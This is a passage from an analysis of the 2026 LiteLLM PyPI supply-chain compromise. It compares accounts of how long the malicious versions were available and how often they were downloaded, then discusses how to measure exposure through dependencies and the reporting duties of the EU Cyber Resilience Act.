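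PyPI's *Incident Report* (2026) traces the attack to Trivy, a security scanner that LiteLLM ran when building its releases. The attackers had compromised Trivy and obtained a key that let them publish, so they did not need a flaw in LiteLLM's own code. They also published malicious versions of another package, telnyx. PyPI explains that attackers can use keys stolen from developers' machines to compromise more packages, and that the cycle continues as long as it yields new keys. heise online's *Supply chain attack on LiteLLM* reports that, in the view of the security firm Endor Labs, one group had been moving between projects in this way since late February. The case therefore involved both spread and a shared component.

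Accounts of how long the versions were available differ widely. LiteLLM's *Security Update* (2026) gives about 40 minutes, FutureSearch's *LiteLLM Hack* gives 46, and NHS Digital's *LiteLLM PyPI Package Compromise*, an alert for England's health service, implies almost three hours.

| Source | Time withdrawn (UTC) | Time available | Downloads of the malicious versions |
|---|---|---|---|
| LiteLLM | About 11:20 | About 40 minutes | Not given |
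| FutureSearch | 11:25 | 46 minutes | 46,996 |
| PyPI | About 13:11 | 2 hours 32 minutes | More than 119,000 |
| NHS Digital | 13:38 | 2 hours 59 minutes | Not given |
| heise online | 16:00 | 5 hours 21 minutes | Not given |

PyPI's account is the most reliable, because PyPI runs the registry and published its timeline nine days later. PyPI received the first report of malware 1 hour 19 minutes after the upload, more than half an hour after FutureSearch says the versions were no longer available. FutureSearch took its number from PyPI's public download logs but seems to have stopped counting too early. If so, the two totals are compatible, with about 1,000 downloads a minute in the first 46 minutes and 700 a minute afterwards. heise online's end time of 16:00 matches the end of the period for which LiteLLM told users to check their systems, so it may be a precaution rather than a measurement.

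heise online also thought it realistic that several hundred thousand systems could be affected, on the basis of 3.4 million downloads a day. Over five hours and 21 minutes, that rate gives about 760,000 downloads. But it includes people who had fixed their projects to an older, safe version, and it treats every download as a different system. The measured total was less than a sixth of that.

The 119,000 downloads don't measure the number of victims. FutureSearch treats 23,142 of the downloads as separate environments in which the malware ran, but many of these may have been automated tests. The malware in version 1.82.7 ran only if a program loaded LiteLLM's gateway component. LiteLLM reports that its official Docker image and cloud service were unaffected. Neither LiteLLM nor PyPI says how many organisations lost credentials.

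The malware was discovered quickly partly by luck. According to FutureSearch, a bug made it launch copies of itself until they overwhelmed the computer, and users noticed. Malware without that bug might have gone undetected for much longer.

OSV (2026) has one record for the compromise. GitLab's *Two LiteLLM versions published containing credential harvesting malware* (2026) lists it under a GHSA number and links to a third identifier, from the Python project's database. None of the three is a CVE number. LiteLLM's STDIO flaw has a CVE number, so a count of CVEs would include a weakness that researchers demonstrated and could miss an attack with 119,000 downloads. OSV's record now also includes another LiteLLM version, which Amazon's scanner flagged in October. If that was a second attack, one record now covers two events seven months apart.

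### Measuring the connections

A dependency graph shows which packages rely on which others, and how far a failure could reach. For example, FutureSearch's study found 2,337 PyPI packages that depend directly on LiteLLM, a library that AI agents use. Of these, 2,054 (88%) declared version requirements that allowed the malicious releases. The study did not trace packages that depend on LiteLLM through another package, so the full number is higher.

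The 88% measures potential exposure. PyPI estimated from normal traffic that only 40–50% of LiteLLM installations were fetching the newest version. The difference is probably mainly due to lock files, which many developers use to limit installations to the exact versions a project has tested. A package can therefore permit a malicious release while most of its users are protected from it. PyPI's estimate also assumes average traffic, but the attack took place on a Tuesday, when traffic may have been higher, which would make the true share lower.

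Researchers can count lock files and "cooldowns", which are settings that make an installer ignore releases newer than a set age, such as three days. A three-day cooldown would have protected a user from both malicious versions. PyPI warns that cooldowns can also delay security fixes, so the most useful statistic would be the share of users whose cooldown makes an exception for such fixes.

Concentration measures how far users depend on the same few components. Economists calculate it by squaring each company's share of a market and adding the results, and the same method works for software. If each user uses exactly one library, the total is the chance that two randomly chosen users have the same one. It is 0.1 for ten equally popular libraries, and 0.83 if one library has 91% of users and nine others have 1% each. flyingpenguin reports that more than 32,000 repositories depend on MCP's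 Python SDK, which suggests high concentration, but calculating it would also require the number of repositories that use something else.

The STDIO case shows a limit of both measures. MCP has official SDKs in ten programming languages, so a graph of packages would show ten separate components, even though they follow the same design. A measure of shared risk would have to include shared specifications as well as shared code.

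Time to patch measures how long a shared weakness remains after its discovery. OX Security's April table marks three of ten products as patched, one as carrying a warning, and the other six only as reported. LangFlow's maintainers took 66 days to acknowledge the report directly. Ten products chosen by one company are too few to represent MCP software, but repeating the table each month for all known dependents would show how quickly they are patched. Recovering from a compromise like LiteLLM's takes more than patching. PyPI removed the malicious versions within hours, but stolen keys work until their owners replace them, and nobody has published data on how quickly owners did so.

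The most direct evidence of systemic risk would be a record of losses, such as money stolen, hours of interruption and recovery costs, that shows which losses had the same cause. Analysts could then distinguish a thousand small losses traced to one software library from a thousand unrelated ones. Insurers and victims hold most of this information and have little reason to share it.

### What mandatory reporting would add

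The EU's Cyber Resilience Act, adopted in 2024, could bring some of that information out. It covers most software and connected devices sold in the EU, and its reporting duties apply from 11 September 2026. A manufacturer that learns attackers are exploiting a vulnerability in its product must send an early warning within 24 hours, a fuller notification within 72 hours, and a final report within 14 days after a fix or workaround becomes available. The reports go to a national computer-incident team and to ENISA, the EU's cybersecurity agency.

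The Act also requires reports of severe incidents, including those that could introduce malicious code into a product or its users' systems. The LiteLLM compromise would appear to qualify if the company behind the package counts as a manufacturer, but it happened almost six months too early to be covered. A vendor would have to report the STDIO flaws only if it had reliable evidence that a malicious actor had used them, so OX Security's tests would not count.

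The resulting tally would resemble a KEV list more than a CVE count, but with better evidence, because vendors can see their own logs and hear from their customers. Vendors would also no longer be free to keep a known attack from the authorities. The tally would still miss attacks that vendors don't notice, and open-source projects outside any commercial activity are exempt. Outsiders may not see much of the data, since manufacturers report to authorities, not the public.

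The reports describe one product at a time, so officials would still have to work out which incidents had a common cause. The component lists required by the Act may help them more. From 11 December 2027, manufacturers must keep a list of the components in each product, covering at least its direct dependencies. They do not have to publish these lists, but national authorities can request them in order to assess how far the EU depends on particular components. With enough of these lists, officials could identify the products that contain a library like LiteLLM before anyone attacks it.
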